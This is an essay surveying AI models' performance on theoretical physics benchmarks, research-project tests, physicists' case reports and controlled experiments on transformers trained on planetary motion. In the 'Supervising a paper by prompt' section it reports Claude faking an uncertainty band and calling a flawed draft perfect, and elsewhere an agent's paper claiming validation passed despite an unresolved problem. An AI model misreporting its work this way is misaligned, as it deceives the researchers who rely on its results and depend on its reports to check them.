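The original question in CritPt's challenge 44 was ambiguous. It concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins sit on a hexagonal lattice and each interacts with three neighbours. The solver must count the lowest-energy states and give their energy to three decimal places, with all the interaction strengths set to 1. Physicists write such interactions with either Pauli matrices, σ, or spin operators, S, which are half as large. Each interaction is a product of two of them, so the energy with Pauli matrices is four times the energy with spin operators, for example −12 instead of −3. The question didn't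 specify which to use, so the auditor wrote out the interactions in terms of σ.

A non-specialist could spot some of the other faults. One PRISM-Physics question about an electron's time of flight gave three options but no distance or speed. In Humanity's Last Exam, the reference value for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ was −√2. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either. The expert who wrote the question made an arithmetic error, and the model's answer of 2 − √2 was correct.

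### How far to trust the corrected scores

The figure of 12 model errors in 250 is probably too low. If a question was defective, the auditors recorded a benchmark error even if the model had also made a mistake. Two reviewers checked 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. Most of these disagreements were over whether the benchmark or the grader was wrong, but in 22 of them one reviewer had recorded a model error. Counting all 22 as model errors would bring the total to at most 34, or about one rejection in seven.

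The auditors also reviewed only rejected answers in these four benchmarks, so any faulty questions among the 252 accepted ones stayed in the test. This matters most for Humanity's Last Exam, where the score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent because the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed in an earlier run. The model averaged about 96 correct answers per attempt before the removal and about 91 after, so it didn't get more questions right. Removing the questions is reasonable if all 86 were defective, and Ansari and colleagues note that the model often had a correct solution where the reference was wrong. But the corrected score depends on the auditors' judgement of those questions.

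CMT-Benchmark gives cleaner evidence. The auditors repaired 29 of its 50 questions or their reference answers, dropped one, and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent, a gain too large to come from dropping one question.

The CritPt result is harder to interpret because so much changed at once. The auditors covered only 56 of the 70 challenges and kept 54. They couldn't see the official answers, so they derived their own, with one specialist responsible for each challenge. The specialists could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves. If an AI tool and the model under test made the same mistake and the specialist missed it, the wrong answer would have counted as correct.

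Neither the selection of challenges nor the repairs explain the gap between 32.3 and 87.5 percent. With the original wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent on the 56 challenges. Even if it had failed every attempt at the other 14, it would have scored 66 percent on all 70, twice the official score. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation, and point to the grader errors they found in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics.

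The tests also differed in tool use. In the Yale tests, GPT-5.6 Sol worked inside OpenAI's Codex and could use tools, whereas Artificial Analysis runs the original CritPt without an agent harness. Tools more than doubled GPT-5's score in 2025, so they probably helped here too. They can't explain the whole gap, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the Yale tests and still scored 54.6 percent on the corrected test, compared with 17.7 percent on the official one. Faulty marking, wrong official answers or both must account for a good part of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much without the official answers and the marks for each challenge.

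Anthropic also had CritPt corrected and got a similar result. According to Ansari and colleagues, it hired experts who corrected 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4 percent over 16 attempts. Anthropic has an interest in high scores for its own model, and its questions and grader differed from Yale's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, both groups found that the original CritPt had failed to measure most of what the models could do.

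CritPt's creators have since released a revised version, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of 70 problems with five attempts at each. The company includes a harder subset of 40 in its general index of AI ability. Models can now run code in an offline computing environment, so a higher score on v2 than on the original won't by itself show that a model has improved.

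The corrected test still separates the systems. The open-weight model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, scored 66.7 percent on the Yale version of CritPt with tools, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 28.2 percent without them. Only the best commercial models are close to the maximum score.

### Fifty unpublished problems

A new set of problems is a good check on the audit because it doesn't depend on anyone's repairs to an old one. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues assembled 50 research-level problems in the autumn of 2026 from specialists in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI. The contributors submitted their own unpublished results or, more often, changed a problem from a recent paper so that the old answer no longer applied.

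One problem is about the Page time of a model black hole, which is roughly when its radiation begins to carry information out. A published paper treats a similar case in five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem is set in four dimensions. The solver has to understand a terse problem statement, adapt the equations, and solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations become singular. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

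To avoid disputes about whether formulas were equivalent, the team gave the agents values for the physical quantities in each problem, including some that weren't needed, and compared numerical results instead of symbolic answers. Each agent attempted the full set twice, once with web search (the "realistic" track) and once without it (the "isolated" track), and could write and run code both times.

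GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search, at an average cost of about $2.30. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, solved 46 with web search. Without web search, both solved 46. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 with web search and 31 without, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 27 and 25, and GLM 5.3 solved 21 and 26.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per track, so small differences in score mean little. An agent that solved 95 percent of such problems on average could easily score 46 on one run and 49 on the next. GLM did better without the web largely because, with the web, it made an early sign error in a group of linked problems that made a series of answers wrong.

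At first Astra appeared to have failed several more problems. The team consulted the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. This agrees with the Yale finding that when a strong model disagrees with the answer key, the key is often wrong. As in the Yale work, an error made by both the expert and the agent would have gone unnoticed, because nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

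No agent solved the one problem that Astra failed with web access. Agents are given a curve and must find a differential equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the wording, but they kept the problem because researchers have to work backwards from imprecise data to the physics behind them.

TheoPhysEval also gives reason to doubt that the plateau on the original CritPt reflects a limit of physics ability. After looking through both sets, Chandra and colleagues judged their own problems to be more advanced on average. Yet Astra solved 98 percent of the TheoPhysEval problems with web access and, according to AnotherWrapper, scored under 32 percent on CritPt. Tools may explain part of that gap, and the difficulty comparison was informal. Even so, a model that can solve the TheoPhysEval problems is unlikely to fail two-thirds of CritPt's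 graduate warm-up exercises because it lacks the physics.

### Memory and contamination

Most agents did about as well without web search, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas that the prompts didn't supply. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized large parts of the theoretical physics literature. Their best example is a problem whose notation comes from a particular background paper. A person would have to look up the paper before starting on the problem, but agents solved it offline. An agent might derive a missing formula from first principles, but it can't derive a notational convention, so it must have encountered the notation before.

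As far as Chandra and colleagues know, none of the answers were publicly available at the time of the tests. For many of the problems, though, a published paper contained a closely related calculation, so an agent could have seen a similar problem even if the answer was unpublished. Knowing the literature isn't cheating, because physicists learn it too. Success shows that an agent can find or recall the right method and adapt it correctly, but not how it would do if no similar calculation existed.

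The answers might also have leaked. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, and Chandra and colleagues say they can't rule out that information reached the models that way. One solution was published after the experiments. The problems are now online, so later models can train on them, and a high score in 2027 will be weaker evidence than the same score in October 2026.

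The Yale results make it implausible that memorized answers explain most of GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. If they did, its scores should have fallen sharply on questions with no public solution. Its corrected scores were 90 to 95 percent on the three benchmarks drawn from public sources and 79 to 87.5 percent on the three that experts wrote from scratch. The second group is harder, which would lower scores even without contamination, but the model had tools only for that group, which may have raised them. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much memorization affected the scores.

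### What is left after the calculation

Chandra and colleagues describe their own problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. The agents have a wide range within this kind of work. The 50 problems cover 11 themes, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. This is the strongest evidence so far that frontier agents can apply known physics in ways that go well beyond inserting numbers into a textbook formula.

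Performance on these problems is narrower evidence of general capability, because the subjects vary much more than the task. In each case someone has already decided what to calculate, made sure that an answer exists and stated the question in words and symbols. The Yale team excluded 549 problems from PRISM-Physics because they depended on images. Much of the research happens before a physicist has a problem like this, since someone has to build a theory, think of a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation that can be done. When a calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues write that, in their experience, current agents are not good at changing direction in this way, and that agents asked to invent problems tend to dwell on details that a person would find dull. They say that these are impressions they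 can't quantify, and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

Ansari and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of the kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than they had in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems. The trial was small and informal, and the problems may be open because they are extremely hard for anyone. But agents also do far worse on the whole research tasks in FrontierPhysics, which physicists have already completed, than on written problems with known answers.

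## Whole research projects and physicists' case reports

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of the written problems in TheoPhysEval with web search, but passed only 23 percent of its attempts at the research projects in FrontierPhysics. It ran in Codex at its highest effort setting in both tests. In FrontierPhysics, the agent has to choose its own method and write a paper, and an attempt passes only if everything essential is right.

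### Fifty-six projects, ten hours each

Forty-two physicists from 26 institutions wrote the tasks, which range from neutron stars and dark energy to ion traps and solder joints. They reported spending an average of about 270 days on each original project, and You and colleagues accepted only projects that had involved at least two weeks of research. The agent has ten hours and can search the literature, write code and run simulations, but it doesn't receive the original paper.

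One task concerns a row of strontium atoms under a laser. Each atom is in either a low-energy state or a highly excited Rydberg state, and an excited atom tends to prevent its neighbours from becoming excited. Changing the laser's frequency switches the row from disorder to an alternating pattern. The agent has to find the frequency at which an ideally long row would switch, but its simulated apparatus holds at most three atoms.

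So it has to measure the small system, build a model from the measurements, simulate longer rows on a computer and extrapolate. The standard trick is to multiply the strength of the pattern by a factor that depends on the row's length, so that the curves for different lengths cross near the critical setting. The factor for a row with free ends differs from the usual one, and the brief leaves the agent to discover this. All three of the attempts by Astra that the physicists reviewed failed. The agent took more measurements than a real laboratory could, skipped the calibration and mishandled the free ends. (The reviewers also found fault with the task: one assumption was unclear, and some of the grading relied on rigid checks for particular words.)

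You and colleagues tested 22 models, with three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of its 168 attempts.

| Model | Attempts passing the numerical checks (%) | Attempts passing overall (%) | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8 | 27.4 | 25 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3 | 23.2 | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3 | 19.6 | 17 | 6 |
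| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0 | 11.3 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5 | 8.3 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 7.1 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

With only 56 tasks, the margin of error is wide. Opus's true pass rate could plausibly be between 18 and 37 percent, and its lead over Astra could be due to chance. But the gap between scores on written problems and scores on projects is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5 percent on the Yale group's corrected version of CritPt and 7.1 percent on the projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems with web search but completed none of the projects.

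Strict marking of the papers can't explain most of the gap, because Astra got all the required numbers right in only 39 percent of its attempts. But a low pass rate on projects is compatible with high accuracy on each step. If a task had ten independent numerical checks and an agent passed each one 91 percent of the time, it would pass all ten only 39 percent of the time. A physicist still needs the whole project to be right, but modest gains in reliability at each step could raise the pass rate a lot.

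Failures on the blockers, the rubric items the physicists considered essential, account for the rest. Opus got the numbers right in 77 attempts, but 31 of those still failed a blocker. The 46 that passed earned, on average, about 95 percent of the points available on the remaining criteria.

### Why Astra's attempts failed

To find out why Astra failed, the physicists who wrote the tasks read the records of its attempts, and a team of reviewers checked their explanations. This analysis covers an earlier round, run at a slightly lower effort setting, in which 143 of 168 attempts failed. Each failure could receive several labels. Insufficient rigour was the most common, at 48 percent, followed by poor physical intuition (34 percent), problems with the literature (27 percent) and failure to follow instructions (26 percent). You et al. conclude that gaps in physics knowledge and errors in execution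 were not the main weaknesses.

One typical lapse in rigour is circular self-verification, in which an agent checks its answer with a method that contains the same mistake. Suppose a student wrongly believes that gravity falls off with the cube of distance and calculates that a planet at 4 astronomical units takes 16 years to orbit the Sun. The student then writes a simulation using the same force law, and it also gives 16 years, which shows only that the arithmetic is consistent. A useful check would compare the law with independent data, such as the orbit of Jupiter, which takes about 12 years at 5.2 astronomical units, while the student's law predicts 27.

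Astra made this kind of mistake in a chemical physics task that required simulating many designs to find those with high yields. In two attempts, it simulated many of the designs differently from the reference, which changed the list of high-yield designs. In one of these attempts, it checked the results with the same model that had produced them. In a quantum information task, it didn't use the required circuit model, and its checks relied on its own assumptions about the circuit.

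Other lapses in rigour involved cases the agent hadn't accounted for. One task was to write a program that measures the imprint sound waves in the early universe left on the distribution of galaxies. Astra's program returned a precise length even when the data contained no such imprint, so it would have misled an astronomer who used it on weak data.

Failures of intuition are harder to define, but some are easy to recognise. In the soldering task, the agent's risk scores barely changed for clearly risky amounts of solder paste, although excess solder can cause short circuits. In an ion trap task, it solved the electrostatics correctly but didn't connect the depth of the trap to the loss of ions in an experiment. In a polymer task, it kept an incorrect sign rule and adjusted other parameters to compensate. The paper then claimed that the model had passed validation, even though its appendix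 described the unresolved problem.

The label for ignoring instructions is more debatable. In one condensed matter task, Astra's attempts passed every numerical test but mostly used a special symmetry argument where the brief required a general method. In other cases, the instruction was partly implicit, though the physicists believed it would be clear to a specialist. Unlike a new student, an agent can't ask the author what a sentence means during the test.

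### Wrong verdicts, and an earlier benchmark

The physicists also found nine attempts that had failed unfairly because the task was unclear, the test was too strict or the AI grader made a mistake. Counting them as passes raises the pass rate in this analysis from 14.9 percent to 20.2 percent. After you and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts, Astra reached 19.6 percent at this effort setting.

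About 6 percent of the failures (9 of 143) were unfair, compared with 95 percent of the rejections that the Yale group reviewed in four written benchmarks. Faulty grading therefore explains much less of the low scores in FrontierPhysics. The other models' failures haven't been checked as closely, so their pass rates may be somewhat too low.

The AI grader was GPT-5.6 Sol. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the first round, it passed 26 of Astra's attempts, compared with Sol's 25, and 44 of Opus's attempts, compared with Sol's 37. The larger difference on Opus's attempts is a good reason not to have a model grade its own work.

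You and colleagues also had the grader mark the physicists' own papers and manuscripts for 33 tasks, using the criteria that applied to them. These averaged 96.2 percent on quality, but the material for three tasks failed a blocker. Astra passed all three of its attempts at one of those tasks. The blockers can therefore include requirements that the original write-up didn't meet. You and colleagues report no scores for other physicists attempting the tasks in ten hours, so we don't know how a capable postdoctoral researcher from a neighbouring field would do.

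An earlier benchmark, *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, April 2026), turned 100 recent papers from *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks that required only theory and computation. The researchers gave six models a code interpreter but no web search, and averaged five attempts at each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 44.27 out of 100. Models could earn points for intermediate steps, so this score is not a pass rate.

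For most of the models, about half of the errors came from choosing the wrong concept or formula, a kind of mistake that You and colleagues found to be less important. The models in PRL-Bench were older and couldn't look anything up, which probably explains some of the difference. The PRL-Bench scores may also be too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on CritPt tripled under the Yale group's corrected evaluation, and PRL-Bench likewise relies on reference answers and an AI judge.

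### A formula for gluons

Benchmarks can only use research that someone has already done. For new results, most of the evidence comes from reports by physicists who worked with the models.

The best documented case concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate how likely gluons are to interact. The amplitude depends on each gluon's momentum and helicity (whether its spin points along its motion or against it). According to the standard argument, the amplitude at tree level, the simplest approximation, is zero if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus.

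Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner, Andrew Strominger and Kevin Weil found an exception, described in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). The standard argument simplifies the calculation by choosing a convenient reference direction. In an arrangement of momenta called the half-collinear regime, this choice makes the expressions for the plus-helicity particles infinite, so the argument no longer applies. The arrangement is possible in a spacetime with two time dimensions, which physicists use for calculations, so nobody will observe it directly in a collider.

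The researchers wanted one formula that would work for any number of gluons. A direct calculation for n gluons involves on the order of n! terms, which is 720 for six gluons and over 3.6 million for ten. According to MPost's *OpenAI*, a trade-press summary, people first worked out the smaller cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the complicated results and proposed the general formula. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) credits the proof to a separate internal model, which ran for about 12 hours.

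The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution and checking it by hand (Harvard Gazette, 2026). They could also use two established tests. The Berends–Giele recursion builds an amplitude for many gluons out of amplitudes for fewer, so it can expose a wrong general formula. The soft limit test requires that, as one gluon's energy approaches zero, the amplitude reduce in a known way to the one without that gluon. Neither test relies on the model's reasoning, so both can check the result independently.

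The model found a pattern that specialists could not find, but the specialists had chosen the question and produced the cases that contained the pattern. MPost's statement that GPT-5.2 "independently identified a mathematical pattern" omits this. The exception wasn't a complete surprise, since the paper cites the physicist Edward Witten's observation that such amplitudes exist only in a very restricted setting. Strominger expected the details to interest mainly specialists in one subfield.

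A follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) says researchers again used GPT-5.2 Pro. In August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) showed that these amplitudes vanish in the general case and noted that recent papers had found nonzero expressions in the half-collinear regime.

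### Supervising a paper by prompt

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, tried something closer to a whole project. In *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), he explains that he chose a calculation at the level of a second-year graduate student, with an established framework and a well-defined goal. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through text prompts, without touching a file himself. The resulting paper deals with the C-parameter, a measure of how particles spread out after a collision, in a region where the usual approximations fail.

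The work took two weeks and used more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens. Duraisamy (2026), an engineer who discussed the paper with physicist colleagues, considers it a real contribution and says it contains a new factorization theorem, a rule for splitting a difficult calculation into simpler parts. He also quotes Schwartz's estimate that the project would have taken one to two years with a student, or three to five months if Schwartz had worked alone without AI. Schwartz describes this as a tenfold acceleration, which matches the upper end of his estimate for working alone. Nobody did the same project without AI for comparison.

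Claude produced a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. Schwartz then examined one of its plots and found that the uncertainty band was largely fake. He had asked for a band that combined three standard sources of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one because it looked too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. From then on, Schwartz checked every step. The blog post *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026) repeats his comparison of Claude to a second-year student who never tires but needs close supervision.

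The finished paper therefore shows what Schwartz and Claude can do together. On its own, the model would have submitted the draft with the fake band, and FrontierPhysics would rightly have failed it. Schwartz is still optimistic about later models. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) shows him at a physics conference with a slide that reads, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not."

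### The attempts nobody publishes

Michael Brenner, Vincent Cohen-Addad and David Woodruff later announced a solution in *Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery* (2026). Ansari and colleagues class this and Schwartz's paper as new results that models derived with expert guidance or external verification. In September, Anthropic published *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* by M. von Hippel, with an addendum by the physicist Lance Dixon. Loops are successive corrections to a calculation in particle physics, and each additional one is usually much harder to compute. Chandra and colleagues cite this work as an example of agents solving mathematically well-defined problems on their own, but they find no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent.

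Physicists disagreed over Steve Hsu's 2025 paper, which he built on an idea from GPT-5, and over Chandrasekaran's quantum gravity preprint a year later. The existence of a paper is therefore not enough to count as a success for AI.

Even if every published result were correct, we couldn't calculate a success rate from them, because hardly anyone writes up failed attempts. Readers would see ten papers if 20 physicists each gave an agent a real problem and half got a publishable result, but they would also see ten if 1,000 physicists tried and only 1 percent succeeded.

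The companies also select which projects to publicize, and they have little reason to feature one that their model ruined. Anthropic introduced Schwartz's essay as a "spotlight" when it launched its science blog, and Weil, who co-wrote the gluon paper, is a vice president at OpenAI. These ties don't make either result wrong, and the gluon formula in particular is easy to test. Schwartz also chose his problem because it looked suitable for AI, so his success is weak evidence of how AI would do on problems that don't.

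Outside the profession, the filter works less well. After writing about AI for Anthropic's science blog, the physicist behind the blog 4gravitons heard from so many readers claiming discoveries that he wrote a post titled "Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong". A specialist who hears only from such amateurs will underestimate what the models can do, and someone who reads only company announcements will overestimate it.

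This makes the Yale group's report unusually valuable, since its agents fully solved none of several open physics problems. The result is still weak evidence about the agents' success rate. If there were five problems and the agents had a 30 percent chance of solving each, they would fail all five about one time in six. The Yale result also doesn't contradict Brenner's, because "open problem" can mean anything from a difficult integral to quantum gravity.

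The contrast with mathematics is more informative because the same kind of agent had succeeded on open conjectures there. A mathematical conjecture is stated precisely, and a computer can sometimes check the proof. Schwartz describes problems in theoretical physics as more nebulous because they depend on intuition and on choosing the right approximation.

Physicists could register a problem publicly before giving it to an agent, then report the outcome whatever it was. We would learn more about the success rate from even 50 such attempts, with the amount of human help recorded, than from another ten success stories.

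### Do agents lack taste?

Some physicists think that agents will remain assistants for now because the agents don't know which problems are worth solving. Chandra and colleagues call this a lack of "taste". Their evidence is their impression, from their own work and conversations, that agents invent dull problems and are poor at switching to an easier question when they get stuck. They add that physicists themselves are far from agreeing on what is interesting.

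The case reports don't test the claim about taste, because Guevara and colleagues chose the gluon problem and Schwartz chose the C-parameter. FrontierPhysics tests it only slightly, because the brief already contains the question.

A few of its tasks come close. In one, Astra studied how a defect in a quantum system behaves at different scales. It found several fixed points (states that look the same at every scale) but couldn't identify which were physically relevant. In a task on metallic glass, it noticed the differences described in the brief but didn't find a physically meaningful quantity to measure them. In both tasks, Astra failed to recognise what mattered among its own results. It is reasonable to expect an agent with this weakness to choose poor problems too, but two tasks from one model aren't enough to establish that.

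A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could ask agents, graduate students and senior physicists for problems in the same narrow field, rewrite the problems in the same style, and have specialists rank them without knowing who proposed which. The specialists' agreement with one another would set the standard. If two of them prefer the same problem only 60 percent of the time, an agent can't be expected to match their choices much more often than that. The students are an important comparison because supervisors usually choose their first problems, so an agent with poor taste by a professor's standards could still do better than most beginners.

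The ability to switch to an easier question needs a different test. Specialists could choose calculations they know to be intractable, each with a simpler, related version worth solving, and score whether an agent finds that version or keeps working on the original. The instructions would have to allow a change of question, because an agent told to solve exactly what it was given may persist only because it is following instructions.

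## Controlled experiments on whether a network trained on motion learns the law

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about a commercial model's training data by building the whole experiment themselves. They pick a law, simulate a large amount of motion that obeys it, and train a network to predict what comes next without showing it the law. Then they test whether the network's behaviour follows the law or depends on shortcuts that happened to work on the training data.

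### A star twice as heavy

Kepler's third law in its school form, P² = R³, is a shortcut of this kind, because it holds only for planets of the Sun. For a light planet orbiting a star of M solar masses, Newton's laws give

P² = R³/M

If a star is twice as heavy as the Sun, a planet at the Earth's distance takes √(1/2), or 0.71, years to orbit it. A rule fitted only to our solar system still gives 1 year. More data on the Sun's planets wouldn't expose the error, since they all orbit the same star.

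Whether this example would expose a neural network that hasn't learned the law depends on the training data and the question. If the simulated stars vary in mass, a star with twice the mass is not a new kind of case. A network given the planet's track may not need the star's mass, because the track shows that the planet moves 1.41 times as fast around the heavier star. Fitting an ellipse to the timed positions would then give a good forecast.

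So predicting positions is a weak test, even for unusual stars. A stronger test is to ask the network for a quantity that was not used in training but follows directly from the law, such as the force on the planet. If the star's mass is doubled, the force on a planet at the Earth's distance also doubles.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues used force in this way. Each of their 10 million simulated systems had one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Half of the sequences listed positions a week apart, and half listed positions six months apart. The researchers divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the transformer predicted positions much as a language model predicts words.

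On systems it had not seen, the network's forecasts had an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect. One step ahead, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still roughly a thousand times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues used a method they call an inductive bias probe to find out what the network had learned besides forecasting. They examined how the network generalised from a few examples of a new task.

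In one of the simpler experiments, a walker moves along a row of five squares. The walker starts on square 1, so the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. The researchers first train a network to predict the next move. They then give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network (continue its training on a new task) on 100 labelled sequences. A network that keeps track of the walker's square should give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label, however the squares are labelled.

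Repeating this with many random labellings yields two scores. The first measures how consistently the network gives the same label to sequences that end on the same square. The second measures how well it tells different squares apart. Both are needed because a network that always gives the same label would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

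The state of a planetary system is a list of continuous numbers, so two states can be nearly the same. Let m_D(x) be the network's output for input x after fine-tuning on a small dataset D whose outputs depend only on the state. For two inputs, the probe calculates

I(x₁, x₂) = −average over datasets D of [m_D(x₁) − m_D(x₂)]²

A value near zero means that the network gives the two inputs similar answers whatever the new task is. (The general definition allows other measures of error, and allows a simple function to convert one answer into the other before the comparison.) The researchers calculate the same quantity, I*, for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state as its input. The network's inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics is then

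IB(s) = average of I(x₁, x₂) over pairs whose I*(x₁, x₂) is close to s

If the network generalises as the oracle does, IB(s) equals s at every level and the results lie on a 45-degree line.

For the orbit network, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. The results were far from the line. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

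### Five laws of gravity

The researchers also tested directly whether the network could predict force. For the planets of our solar system, they fine-tuned it on the true force vectors at one percent of the positions and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states predicted the forces well.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using 10,000 simulated systems. They then ran a symbolic regression on its predictions to look for a formula in terms of the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r² times a constant. They repeated the search on five samples of the predictions, each of which they call a galaxy.

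| Sample | Formula that best summarised the network's force predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same search, run on the oracle's predictions, found Newton's law all five times, so the search method could find it.

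Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when no good one exists, so a formula containing the cosine of a cosine does not show that the network calculates one. The table is better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that the network had learned five strange laws.

The comparison also favored the oracle, which received the planets' masses as part of the state, while the network received only positions. A light planet's track doesn't reveal its own mass, and the simulated planets' masses differed by factors of up to 10,000. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which would let a good learner work out the missing constant.

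Two other results suggest that the missing mass isn't the whole explanation. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem, but the network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses from the same range. Both bodies then move noticeably, so it should be possible to compare their masses from their tracks. The recovered formula was m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

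Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information for the task it was trained on and had lost other details. This suggests that a network trained on orbits could likewise continue a trajectory without representing the force in a form that helps with other tasks.

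### Why the force did not appear

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a Stanford team traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with a random list of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn the map of space from examples, including that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When the team examined the trained network that Vafa's group had released, the best linear estimate of a bin's coordinate had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. The inverse-square law requires an accurate distance, which is hard to get from such a map.

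More data helps, but finer bins need a lot of it. In small experiments with sine waves, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The first of the team's three changes was to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, so the network didn't need to learn a map. In long forecasts, small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to tolerate such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, the network forecast better than the binned version at every dataset size the team tried.

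Even so, the network had learned the shape of the orbit, which Kepler described, more than the force that Newton used to explain it. With the last 100 positions as input, its internal activations encoded the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). The third change cut the input to the last two positions, which reversed the pattern, with an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

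The 100-position network still gave the better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. In this experiment, a developer who chose the network with the lower forecasting error would therefore pick the one with the weaker representation of force.

The team describes its changes as minimal, but the third supplies a substantial part of the answer. It effectively builds in the fact that position and velocity are enough to determine what happens next, which physicists took a long time to discover.

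The two-position network would also fail the doubled-star test. Every orbit in its training data was around a star of the same mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but measuring its acceleration takes a third, so nothing in the input would indicate that the star had changed. The network has learned the pull of one star. To cover stars of any mass, a network would need more positions or the mass as an input.

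*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which networks that predict planetary motion are also trained to output the force, energy and angular momentum. Because the training labels supply these quantities, this approach can't show that a network would find them unaided, though it may be a sensible way to build a better simulator.

### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

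*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) objects to using full fine-tuning to measure what a network has learned. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so a bad force prediction afterwards might mean that the fine-tuning erased something useful.

To check, they repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network frozen and fitted a linear probe, a single weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to read off the force. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between the network's predictions and the true force was 0.05. The deeper layers changed most. Their activations kept their relation to mass but became less closely related to the planet's speed and to its distance, which the network needs to produce an inverse-square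 law.

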